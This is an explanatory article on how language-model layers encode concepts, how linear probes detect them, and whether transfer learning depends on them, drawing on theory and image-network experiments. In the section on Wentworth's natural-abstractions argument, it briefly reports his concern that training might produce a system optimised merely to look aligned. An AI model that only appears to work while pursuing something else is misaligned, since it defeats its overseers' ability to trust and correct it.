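# Concept representations in the intermediate layers of language models and their role in transfer learning

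## Layers, activations, probes and transfer learning

Transfer learning means reusing what a model learned on one task to do better on another. In language technology, the usual starting point is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This first stage, called pretraining, is expensive, but afterwards a few thousand labelled examples are often enough to train the same network to classify film reviews, for example. A network trained from scratch would need far more examples.

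Researchers disagree about why this works. One explanation is that the intermediate layers, the stages of computation between the network's input and its final layer, encode concepts, and that a model learning a new task reuses the ones it needs. Concepts here are properties of the text, or of what it describes, that people can label, such as sentiment, language or truth. Judging this explanation requires knowing what a layer computes, how researchers look for a concept in it, and the different meanings of "transfer".

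### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. One example is Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training). When it receives the sentence "I aim to reach a million followers this year", it first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A learned table, the embedding, holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. At this point the list for "reach" does not depend on the surrounding words.

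That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector for each token to which each of the model's 32 layers adds its result. This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two steps inside a layer, both of which are additions to the stream.

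Attention comes first. For each token, the attention block compares that token's vector with its own and those of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of (transformed) vectors to the stream. This is the only step at which information moves between tokens, and it moves in one direction: "followers" can affect the vector for "year", never the reverse. Then the feed-forward block works on each token alone. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers, and adds those too. Writing h(l) for a token's vector after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling,

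h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

After layer 32, the model multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks the next token from that distribution.

The activation at layer l, written h(l), is the list of numbers the network computes there for a given input. Each layer computes 4,096 numbers per token, so a twelve-token sentence produces about 1.6 million numbers across the 32 layers, with no labels to show what any of them represents.

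What one finds in a layer's activations depends on the method used to read them. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) applied the model's own output matrix directly to the activations of two 32-billion-parameter models and recovered almost nothing until the final layers. When they first trained a correcting map for each layer, the token the model would eventually choose was the leading candidate at about 20% of positions from layer 1. Some of that 20% may come from the map itself, since 226 million tokens of training text are enough to learn which words tend to follow which.

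### Training a probe

Researchers usually look for a concept in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from those activations while the model's weights stay frozen. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put linear probes on successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading without affecting the network. Language researchers had tried similar classifiers a year earlier, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but later work on layers usually cites Alain and Bengio's paper.

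The sentence about followers comes from *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which investigates whether Llama 3 8B encodes the concept of ambition. A second language model wrote pairs of examples with similar structure, one showing ambition and the other not. In the partner of the followers sentence, someone posts that she needs the followers to see something. A prompted classifier then relabelled every example, and the researchers kept only the pairs with opposite labels, 11,854 examples in all. Half of these were labelled as showing ambition, so guessing scores 50%.

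Next they ran every example through the frozen model and stored the activation of the last token at each layer. (The last token, because attention looks only backwards and no other position has the whole text to draw on.) They set aside 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. Training a probe at layer l then means finding the W and b in

p = softmax(W h(l) + b)

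Here W holds one row of 4,096 weights for each possible label, b holds one number per label, and p is the list of probabilities the probe assigns to the labels. With only two labels, a single row of weights is enough. Each layer has its own probe, and gradient descent adjusts that probe's W and b step by step to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the model's own weights. Alain and Bengio note that this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

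Only accuracy on the held-out examples counts. For example, *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that probed for five personality traits with just 60 questionnaire statements. A probe with 4,096 weights per label can fit almost any labelling of 60 examples, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training set is meaningless. Harada and Hamada therefore trained on 59 statements, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every statement. Chance accuracy was about one in five.

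The probe for ambition classified 81% of the test examples correctly at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. At the embedding, before the first layer, its accuracy was close to 50%, as expected, because the last token's embedding contains no information about the words before it. When the researchers scrambled the training labels or the inputs, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer.

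The 50% baseline is too low to make that result conclusive. Abdelwahab and colleagues also averaged the raw embeddings of all the tokens in each example, without using any layer, and a probe on that average scored 87%. Most of the accuracy is therefore available from the words alone, regardless of their order. On longer stories, however, the last-token probe followed where ambition came and went sentence by sentence and the average did not, so the layers do contribute something. Alain and Bengio had found a similar effect with images. Passing handwritten digits through a completely untrained network cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, which shows that random processing can make things easier to classify. For this reason, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares its probes with probes on the untrained model and on random numbers of the same shape, and other researchers report selectivity,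 a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones it can only memorise.

A probe's score can also rise over the layers without the network gaining any information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so the layer as a whole cannot contain anything about the input that the previous layer lacked, although a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens through attention. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks distil information into a convenient form. When a concept is linearly readable at layer 15 but not at layer 3, the network may already have had the information at layer 3, in a form that no weighted sum could extract.

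### Three things called transfer

There are three common ways to get the model to do a new job, such as sorting customer complaints by urgency.

In frozen-feature transfer, the pretrained network stays fixed and only a small output model learns, from labelled examples, to map activations to answers. Training a probe is mechanically the same, but engineers use transfer to get the answers, while researchers use probes to learn what a layer holds. Alain and Bengio remarked that probes can predict labels from a different domain for the same reason that layers transfer between vision tasks. A good probe score is therefore not independent evidence for why frozen-feature transfer works, at least when the concept and the new task are the same, because the probe is itself a case of such transfer. Showing that a task reuses a concept requires a task that differs from the concept.

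Fine-tuning trains the network's own weights further on the new task. This changes the activations, so the network can form features it lacked after pretraining and lose some it had. A probe on the original network therefore gives incomplete evidence of what the fine-tuned network relies on.

The third way changes no weights. The user describes the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model answers in text. Information in the activations then has to pass through the remaining layers and the unembedding, where much of it can be lost. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compared probing and prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to classify queries along three axes, and an answer counted as correct only if all three were right. A probe on the activations scored 94.02%, while the model scored 68.04% when prompted with four examples. The comparison somewhat favours the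 probe, which was trained on a labelled dataset. A classifier that used only which words occurred in the query, without any language model, also scored well above the prompted model, at 83.26%. The gap between probe and prompt therefore cannot all be knowledge that the model has but fails to express.

The debate over whether transfer needs concepts concerns frozen-feature transfer and fine-tuning. Questions about depth, and about whether a concept found in one kind of text can still be read in another, mostly concern frozen activations. Whether removing or strengthening a concept changes what a model later learns is a question about fine-tuning, for which frozen features provide only suggestive evidence. Prompting is mainly a comparison, because it shows what the model does unaided.

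### Four claims about a concept

People who write that a model "has" a concept may mean any of four things:

1. The concept is readable from a layer.
2. The concept has a direction or a unit of its own there.
3. The model uses the concept to produce its output.
4. New tasks depend on the concept.

A probe measures whether a concept is readable from a model's activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that readability is well defined only for a specific model, layer, feature and set of test texts. The concept is then linearly readable if a linear probe with some weights W and bias b keeps the average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. The choice of feature can determine the result. Lee and colleagues cite a small network trained on records of Othello games, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75%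 accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

The claim that a concept has its own direction is stronger than the claim that a probe can detect it. Every two-label linear probe gives a direction, its row of weights, but that direction may depend on whatever accompanies the concept in the training text, such as talk of careers and targets in the case of ambition. A direction for ambition itself should respond to ambition and little else. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where the activation h is the sum of one vector for each concept present. Sharkey and colleagues add that the length of each vector should track how strongly the concept applies.

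The linear representation hypothesis is useful when it is applied to one feature at a time. The claim that every feature corresponds to a single direction is false for some models. Researchers have found days of the week laid out in a circle, for instance, which no single direction captures. Lee and colleagues argue that hardly anything could refute the weaker claim that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the intended features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, to look for such directions without naming the concepts beforehand.

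Testing whether a model uses a concept requires intervening on the model. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes find correlations, and that a successful probe should be treated only as a hypothesis about what the network does. In a study of personality traits, Harada and Hamada picked out neurons that responded selectively to one trait, forced them to extreme values, and checked both the probe's prediction and the label the model then generated. The probe's prediction changed to the intended trait in up to roughly 80% of cases, but the model's label did so in only up to roughly 50%, and it sometimes changed to an unintended trait. These were large interventions, covering 30% of the neurons in the layer or model.

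None of this shows that new tasks depend on the concept. A model might use sentiment constantly to predict text when a new task does not need it, or a new task might rely heavily on a concept that the model barely used in its original predictions. The direct test is to remove the concept, train the model on the new task, and see whether learning suffers. Even if it clearly does, that shows only that the concept helps, not that transfer is impossible without it.

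One view is that a model can learn new tasks from little data because its intermediate layers already encode the concepts those tasks need, and that transfer would fail without them. A second is that pretraining can help in other ways, such as by providing a better starting point for further training, so transfer can succeed even when the pretraining task and the new task share no concepts. A third is that probes can't establish what the model uses or what carries over to a new task, because they only show what an outside classifier can read from the activations.

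## The case that transfer learning requires concepts inside the network

Suppose a company's staff mark 200 customer complaints as urgent or not urgent, and an engineer trains a small output model on a frozen language model's activations for those complaints. Suppose the output model then sorts new complaints well. Two hundred examples are far too few to teach the output model English, what a deadline is, or what a threat to cancel sounds like. One explanation for its success is that the language model already encoded concepts like these.

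### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A network learns a new task from few examples.
2. Few examples cannot teach the concepts on which the task depends.
3. So the pretrained network must already encode those concepts, in a form the new task can use.

The list leaves out a premise that the conclusion needs, which is that the network uses those concepts to solve the task. An output model that relied only on the word "immediately" could sort many complaints correctly without any concept of urgency.

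Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that networks that transfer well have learned "general and reliable concepts". Features that are accidents of one dataset, such as the snow that lets a network tell wolves from huskies in a particular set of photographs, would be no use for other tasks. But reusing a trained network works very well, even with little new data, so he infers that its features must include robust patterns that help across problems.

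This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a concept in Freiesleben's sense need not be one that any person has. For example, an image classifier may identify sweaters by a texture that predicts them well but that people don't use. He speculates that useful concepts of this kind probably outnumber human ones, and he doubts that single units store the concepts. If concepts must be properties that people can label, he has shown only that networks have features that transfer.

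To show that some of these features are human concepts, he draws on a method for image classifiers by Kim and colleagues. A researcher trains a linear probe for a concept and checks whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the network's predictions. The method can't find concepts that people lack, since someone has to supply examples of each concept. It can also mislabel a direction. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the images, for example, the direction labeled "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

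Other researchers treat transfer as a test of whether something is a concept at all. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) looked for combinations of inputs that affect a network's output only when all of them are present, as "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner. The same combinations recurred across examples and across networks trained for the same task. This is evidence that the combinations are stable, but it doesn't show whether a new task would reuse them.

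The premise that few examples can't teach the concepts has some mathematical support. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) point out that when inputs have many dimensions and examples are scarce, any learner without prior knowledge will do badly, because it can't estimate its parameters reliably. They make this precise for tasks in which a flat boundary separates the two labels, using a lower bound on the error of learning each task alone. The bound covers algorithms that treat all directions in the input space alike, which is one way to define "no prior knowledge". So a learner that succeeds with few examples must have had prior knowledge of some kind, but that knowledge need not have consisted of concepts, since pretraining might also help by, say, supplying better starting weights.

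### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), makes a related argument that begins with pretraining. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asks whether a network trained only to predict its data would learn to encode human values in a way that later training could use.

Wentworth argues that good prediction isn't enough for that. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything that trees do, but nobody could easily point to the part of it that corresponds to "tree". He calls the way a concept sits inside a model its embedding (not to be confused with token embeddings). The embedding of "tree" is extremely complicated in the simulation, but in real neural networks it is often as simple as a single neuron or a direction in the activations of a few neurons.

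His explanation is that the simulation passes around enormous amounts of information and a network can't, so the network has to summarise. Some summaries are much better than others. The exact position of each molecule in a tree doesn't affect anything far away, because noise in between wipes out the signal, but the tree's presence does. Wentworth calls a summary of everything about a thing that is relevant far away a natural abstraction, and it stays much the same whatever counts as "far away". Networks with different designs and training data should therefore learn many of the same abstractions.

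In the transfer step, a second learner with access to the pretrained network and some data about what people want can score well by using the network's existing embedding of human values. But people's labels are only a rough stand-in for their values, and a learner with enough good data could score even better by modelling how people produce the labels. The data would therefore have to be good enough to identify the values, but not good enough for the learner to work out how people produce the labels. Wentworth concedes that this range of data quality may not exist.

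Wentworth puts a probability of about 70% on a broad class of predictive systems ending up with a simple embedding of human values. Given such an embedding, he estimates a 10–20% chance of getting an aligned AI by this path. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 10–20% does not estimate how often ordinary transfer reuses concepts, because the main failure he expects is a system that training has optimised to look as if it works. The 70% also doesn't imply that prediction requires simple embeddings, since his own simulation predicts perfectly without them.

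Later work suggests that having the concept in the network may not be enough for transfer. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (2025) studies how a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker source of feedback, and treats this as transferring a latent concept to the strong model. The paper proves that this can work by drawing on knowledge the strong model already has. It also proves that naive fine-tuning has fundamental limits, which a refinement-based method overcomes.

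### A network that cannot learn features

Another way to test whether transfer depends on learned features is to study a network that can't learn any. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) analysed networks as their layers become infinitely wide. With one common way of scaling the weights, the network approaches the neural tangent kernel limit, where the output sums contributions from so many neurons that each needs to change only by a vanishing amount. The network can still learn its first task, but its intermediate features stay essentially as they were at random initialisation, so pretraining doesn't help when those features are frozen and reused for a new task.

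Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text. In the tangent-kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that could learn features, the vectors for cities were separated from those for states. Yang and Hu also derived a different scaling that lets features change at infinite width. The resulting networks beat the tangent-kernel ones at word analogies and at recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. Yang and Hu call feature learning "crucial for pretraining and transfer learning".

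An online post, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, went further and claimed that tangent-kernel networks can't do transfer learning at all. Wentworth objected in the comments that training on the first task still moves the network's starting point, which can affect how fast the second task converges and which of many possible solutions it reaches. The author then softened the claim to "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". For example, two tasks that both involve eyes would help each other only if eyes were correlated with the answer in the same way in both. Reversing the sign of the second task's answers would turn the help into harm. The author doubted that such a weak effect could explain the success of transfer in practice but admitted to having no empirical proof.

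If that is right, useful transfer depends on features the network learned, whether or not people have names for them.

### The theory of shared representations

The formal version of the argument goes back to Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). Baxter imagines a learner that faces a stream of related tasks, which he calls an environment. For example, recognising the letter A and recognising B are separate tasks, and a step that straightens rotated characters would help with all such tasks. A learner that has seen enough of them can learn such shared steps and use them on new characters. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

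For features in a neural network, Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task is at most on the order of

a + b/t

where t is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. Take a = 100 and b = 1,000,000, and ignore constant factors. One task alone then needs about a million examples, but with 10,000 tasks each needs only 200. The tasks share the cost of finding the features. Baxter warns that whatever a learner picks up from a single task is likely to be specific to that task.

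Maurer and colleagues write each predictor as f(h(x)). The function h turns an input x into a list of features and is the same for every task, while f turns the features into the answer for one task. In frozen-feature transfer, h is the pretrained network up to the chosen layer and f is the new output model. They note that h can be reused on unknown tasks only if some common law lies behind all the tasks. In their bound for new tasks, the part that comes from having to learn h typically shrinks with more training tasks but not with more examples per task. This fits practice poorly, because there are often few training tasks with a lot of data for each.

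Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, remove this limitation by assuming that the training tasks are diverse, in a sense they define. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

excess error on the new task ≤ (1/ν) · √[(C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)] + √[C(F) / m]

The excess error is how much worse the learner's predictions are than those made with the true features and output model. The learner has n examples from each of t training tasks and m examples from the new task. C(H) is the complexity of the set of possible feature functions, and C(F) is the complexity of the set of possible output models. In simple cases, each is roughly the number of parameters to learn.

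The term containing m is the error from learning the new output model from the new examples. The larger term is the error from using imperfect features. Its numerator counts everything the learner had to learn in pretraining, one set of features and t output models, and its denominator is the total number of pretraining examples. With unlimited pretraining data, the error from imperfect features disappears, and the new task needs only about C(F) examples, compared with about C(H) + C(F) for a learner starting from scratch. If the inputs have 4,096 dimensions and the tasks share 10 linear features, the guarantee for the new task depends on 10/m instead of 4,096/m, so the same guarantee needs about 400 times fewer examples.

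The result explains how a few examples can be enough. It shows that learning takes few examples if the tasks share a set of features, the learner's class of functions contains those features, and the inputs have the same distribution in every task. The argument depends on the converse, that tasks must share features whenever learning takes few examples, and the result doesn't show this. It also covers only frozen features, and Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

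The argument about ν, which measures diversity, is closer to a claim of necessity. During pretraining, the learner observes only the answers that the true features lead to, not the features themselves. If no training task depends on some component of the features, the learner can't distinguish the true component from a spurious one. If a new task then needs that component, Tripuraneni and colleagues write, "transfer learning will not be possible". This statement concerns learners that can use only what they learned about the features from the training tasks.

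Each linear task is a list of weights on the shared features, and the condition is that these lists span the feature space. Suppose there are two features and 100 training tasks. If 50 tasks use only the first feature and 50 use only the second, each with a weight of 1, then ν is 0.5. If 99 use the first and one uses the second, ν falls to 0.01 and the first term of the bound becomes 50 times larger. Offsetting that increase takes 2,500 times as many pretraining examples per task. If all 100 use the first feature, ν is zero and the bound provides no guarantee.

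Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, prove something closer to the converse, though for a much simpler model. They pretrain a linear network on one task, freeze its features, and train an output model on a second task. (They call this fine-tuning.) With unlimited pretraining data, one can rearrange their formula for the error on the second task as

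error = (1 − p) · [1 − α² · (1 − 1/(1 + χp)²)]

Here p is the number of new examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and is below 1. The alignment α is 0 if the tasks are unrelated and 1 if they are the same, and χ measures how strongly pretraining amplified the direction that the first task depends on. A network trained from scratch has an error of 1 − p.

When p = 0.1, training from scratch gives an error of 0.9. If χ is very large, identical tasks bring the error close to zero, and an alignment of 0.5 brings it to about 0.68. With no alignment, it stays at 0.9. Lauditi and colleagues conclude that, after very strong feature learning, the second task needs few examples if and only if it has a substantial component along the feature learned from the first. Alignment is therefore necessary for efficient learning, but a network without it still learns the second task at the ordinary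 rate. When the pretraining data are limited, the learned features can do harm, and training from scratch may work better.

None of these results singles out concepts. If features h work for a set of linear tasks, any reversible mixture of them works just as well, because the output models can undo the mixing. The "components" in the theory may be sentiment and urgency, or two unnamed blends of them.

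### Two concepts in a very small network

As a toy example, suppose film reviews vary in two ways. The concept c₁ is 1 if the wording is praise and −1 if it is criticism, and c₂ is 1 if the reviewer is sincere and −1 if ironic. A frozen network has two units, one storing c₁ + c₂ and the other c₁ − c₂.

| Review | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ + c₂ | c₁ − c₂ | c₁ × c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere praise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
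| Ironic praise | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sincere criticism | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Ironic criticism | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Neither unit is a concept. When the first unit is 0, for example, the wording could be praise or criticism. But a linear head (an output model that uses only a weighted sum) recovers c₁ exactly by averaging the two units. Transfer to a task about wording therefore doesn't require a unit for wording.

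The reviewer's real opinion is c₁ × c₂, because ironic praise is criticism and ironic criticism is praise. No linear head can compute this product, even though both concepts are perfectly readable. If the head's score is a times the first unit, plus b times the second, plus a constant e, then the two kinds of review with a favourable opinion score 2a + e and −2a + e, which add up to 2e. The two with an unfavourable opinion score 2b + e and −2b + e, which also add up to 2e. To put the favourable ones above zero and the unfavourable ones below it, e would have to be both positive and negative.

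A head with one non-linear step avoids this problem because it can compute c₁ × c₂ exactly, by subtracting the size of the second unit from the size of the first and halving the result. Whether the network encodes a concept "in usable form" therefore depends partly on the output model that will use it, so encoding all the concepts a task depends on doesn't guarantee transfer.

The reverse can fail too. Suppose the network stores only the sum s = c₁ + c₂, and a distributor wants sincere praise to print on a poster. That is the task "s is above 0", and it transfers perfectly. Anyone describing the task would say that it depends on wording and sincerity. But neither can be recovered from s, because ironic praise and sincere criticism both give 0. (If the four kinds of review are equally common, a linear probe for wording would still score 75%, which a careless researcher might take as evidence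 that the network encodes it.)

A defender of the argument can reply that "sincere praise" is itself a concept and that the network encodes it. This reply is fair and saves the argument, but it has a drawback.

### When the claim is true by definition

Training a linear head on frozen features is the same operation as training a linear probe, except that the labels are answers to a task rather than labels for a concept. For the same training and test data, saying that a task transfers to frozen features with 90% accuracy therefore means the same as saying that its answer is linearly readable from those features with 90% accuracy.

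If a task's answer can count as one of the concepts the task needs, then frozen-feature transfer with a linear head always requires a linearly readable concept. This is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it and it explains nothing. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name the concept beforehand and choose one that differs from the answer. For example, the claim that sorting complaints by urgency requires the network to encode deadlines could turn out to be false.

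Transfer learning on frozen features does strictly require the activations to preserve the information the new task needs. If two inputs produce identical activations, no output model can give them different answers. For example, a network that stores only s can't be used to separate ironic praise from sincere criticism. Fine-tuning may avoid this limit because it changes the weights that merged the two inputs.

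The argument is stronger as a claim about efficiency. An answer is linearly readable if suitable weights exist, but the engineer still has to find them from 200 complaints, which many different sets of weights will fit. Success with so few examples suggests that training could find the right direction easily. In the model that Lauditi and colleagues analyse, for example, the features include every direction in the input from the start, so the answer to the second task is linearly readable with or without pretraining. Pretraining adds strength along one direction, which reduces the number of examples needed.

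### What many tasks require together

A network can solve a single task using only a blend of concepts, as in the poster task. This becomes harder when the network must solve many different tasks, and a short proof shows this for linear tasks.

Suppose k different weighted sums of k concepts are all linearly readable, and that the sums are linearly independent, meaning that no sum is a weighted combination of the others. Let c be the list of the k concept values for an input, and let A be the k × k matrix whose rows hold the weights of each sum, so that the list of sums is A c. Since the sums are linearly readable from the activation h, some weights W and constants b give

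A c = W h + b

The rows of A are linearly independent, so A has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by it gives

c = (A⁻¹ W) h + A⁻¹ b

Each concept is therefore linearly readable too, even if no task is to predict a single concept on its own. In the film example, c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ are enough to recover both wording and sincerity.

The proof needs the sums as numbers. A task that reveals only whether a sum is above zero, like the poster task, gives much less information. The proof also assumes that the readings are exact, and errors can grow badly when the tasks are similar. For example, subtracting c₁ + 0.9c₂ from c₁ + c₂ and multiplying by 10 gives c₂. An error of 0.1 in each reading can then make c₂ wrong by 2, which is the whole distance between sincere and ironic. The diversity measure of Tripuraneni and colleagues, ν, reflects the same problem. It is 1 for the sum and difference of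 c₁ and c₂, but about 0.001 for the two similar sums.

The guarantee fails if a network stores fewer than k sums. In that case, no set of linear probes can recover all k concepts if every combination of their values occurs. This makes precise the idea that concepts become more readable as tasks become more varied. A network can succeed at a few tasks while blending concepts together, but each additional independent task limits how it can blend them.

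Predicting the next word looks like a very varied set of tasks. Llama 3 8B scores each of its 128,000 possible tokens with a different weighted sum of the last layer's 4,096 numbers. If the log-odds of one next word against another were always a weighted sum of k concepts, a model that predicted perfectly would need every such sum to be linearly readable at its final layer. If k of those sums were independent, all k concepts would be readable there. It is a strong assumption that the log-odds always take this form. A reviewer's real opinion surely affects which words come next, and in the film example it is wording multiplied by sincerity, not a weighted sum of the two. The proof would then apply only if real opinion counted as a further concept. It would also concern only the final layer, whereas the argument from transfer is usually about earlier layers.

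The proof also does not single out the named concepts. Once k independent sums are readable, so is every other weighted sum of the same concepts, such as 0.3 times wording minus 1.7 times sincerity. A varied set of linear tasks can force a network to make sincerity readable, but the tasks do not favor keeping sincerity in a unit, or along a direction, that responds to nothing else.

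## The case that transfer can succeed without shared concepts

The engineer with 200 labelled complaints could fine-tune the whole language model instead of training an output model on frozen activations. Fine-tuning starts from all of the pretrained weights, which differ from random weights in ways unrelated to deadlines or threats to cancel. Those differences could explain why fine-tuning works, even if the model had no concept of either beforehand.

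People who hold this second view can accept that networks contain concepts, but they deny that transfer needs them. Pretraining tends to leave weights at sizes that let signals pass through many layers without growing or shrinking too much. It can also leave the network at a point where small changes to the weights reliably reduce the error, which makes further training easier. The network may have learned operations that help with almost any task, such as finding an earlier token and copying it. If the new task needs a feature that pretraining didn't supply, fine-tuning can build it.

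To test this, researchers destroy the features that pretraining produced, or pretrain on data that could not have produced them, and measure how much of the benefit is left:

share recovered = (partial − scratch) / (full − scratch)

Here "scratch" is the score without pretraining, "full" is the score with ordinary pretraining, and "partial" is the score with the features missing. If these are 70, 90 and 85, the share recovered is 75%. A high share shows that most of the benefit is available without the features, but an ordinary pretrained network may still use them to get that benefit.

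### Keeping only the scale of the weights

Researchers first drew this distinction in computer vision. Hospitals have few labelled scans, so it became standard to pretrain a network on ImageNet (about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes) and fine-tune it on medical images. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transfusion* on about 250,000 photographs of the retina. They scored each network by the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.4% without pretraining and 96.7% with it.

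To see what the pretrained weights contributed, they replaced the weights in each layer with random ones that had the same mean and variance. This keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every feature. Networks initialized this way trained considerably faster than those with ordinary random weights. With only 10,000 training images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from scratch, 94.4% with the scale alone and 94.8% with the full pretrained weights, so the scale recovered about 73% of the benefit of pretraining. With 50,000 images it recovered half of a much smaller benefit, and with 100,000 the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other.

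With 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a network about a third as large scored 93.6% from scratch and gained only 0.3 points from pretraining. More than half of ResNet-50's gain therefore came from compensating for its being too large for the data.

Raghu and colleagues found some feature reuse, mostly in the lowest layers. But the network did equally well when they replaced the pretrained first layer with striped edge detectors generated from a formula. The features reused in that layer were therefore generic enough to obtain without training on photographs.

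*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on five medical datasets and four networks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, an image transformer. "Scale" means random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. Higher scores are better, but the measure differs between datasets, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

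| Images (number) | ResNet-50: scratch | Scale | Full | DeiT-S: scratch | Scale | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas (3,662) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
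| Lymph-node tissue (327,680) | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

Scale alone recovered nearly all of the benefit only for ResNet-50 on lymph-node tissue, where the whole benefit was 0.012, hardly more than the variation between runs. On the small retina dataset, it recovered 7% of the benefit for ResNet-50 and 18% for DeiT-S. On skin lesions, the dataset most like ImageNet, ResNet-50 performed worse with scale alone than with ordinary random weights.

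Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was a special case that applies to large datasets that look little like ImageNet. This fits the chest X-rays, but it doesn't explain why scale alone recovered 73% of the benefit with 10,000 retinal images in one experiment and 7% with 3,662 in the other. The two experiments used different image sizes, training settings and scoring, any of which might be responsible.

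The DeiT-S columns are more relevant to language models, which are also transformers. The full weights helped on every dataset, including the two largest, and scale contributed little or nothing. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that a transformer relies less on built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together, so even a large medical dataset is too small to teach it features as good as those it learns from ImageNet.

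### Easier training

Feature reuse doesn't explain the whole gap between "scale" and "full", though, because redrawing the weights at random also destroys the way they work together during training. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the gradient, which determines the direction in which each weight is adjusted. Training computes it backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights along the way. The gradient grew quickly as it passed back through the layers of a random ResNet-50, but it stayed stable in a pretrained one because the pretrained weights shrink the gradient in the directions where it is largest. The mean and variance of the weights don't capture this.

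Easier training is probably not the whole benefit of pretraining, because what the pretraining images show also matters. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that had to read digits in 600 photographs of house numbers. Pretraining on handwritten digits clearly improved its accuracy, but pretraining on the same number of clothing pictures, with the same number of classes, barely helped.

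Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, destroyed the shared features in the new task, without altering the pretrained weights, by cutting each image into square blocks and shuffling them. Large blocks still show parts of objects, but one-pixel blocks preserve only the collection of colours in the image. They used photographs, clip art and quick line drawings to compare ImageNet-pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch.

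Block size affected accuracy and training speed differently. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage comes from shared features. On line drawings, which look least like ImageNet, the advantage did not follow this pattern. Pretrained networks trained at nearly the same speed at every block size, while networks trained from scratch became drastically slower as the blocks got smaller. So pretraining sped up training even when the images no longer contained detectable shapes.

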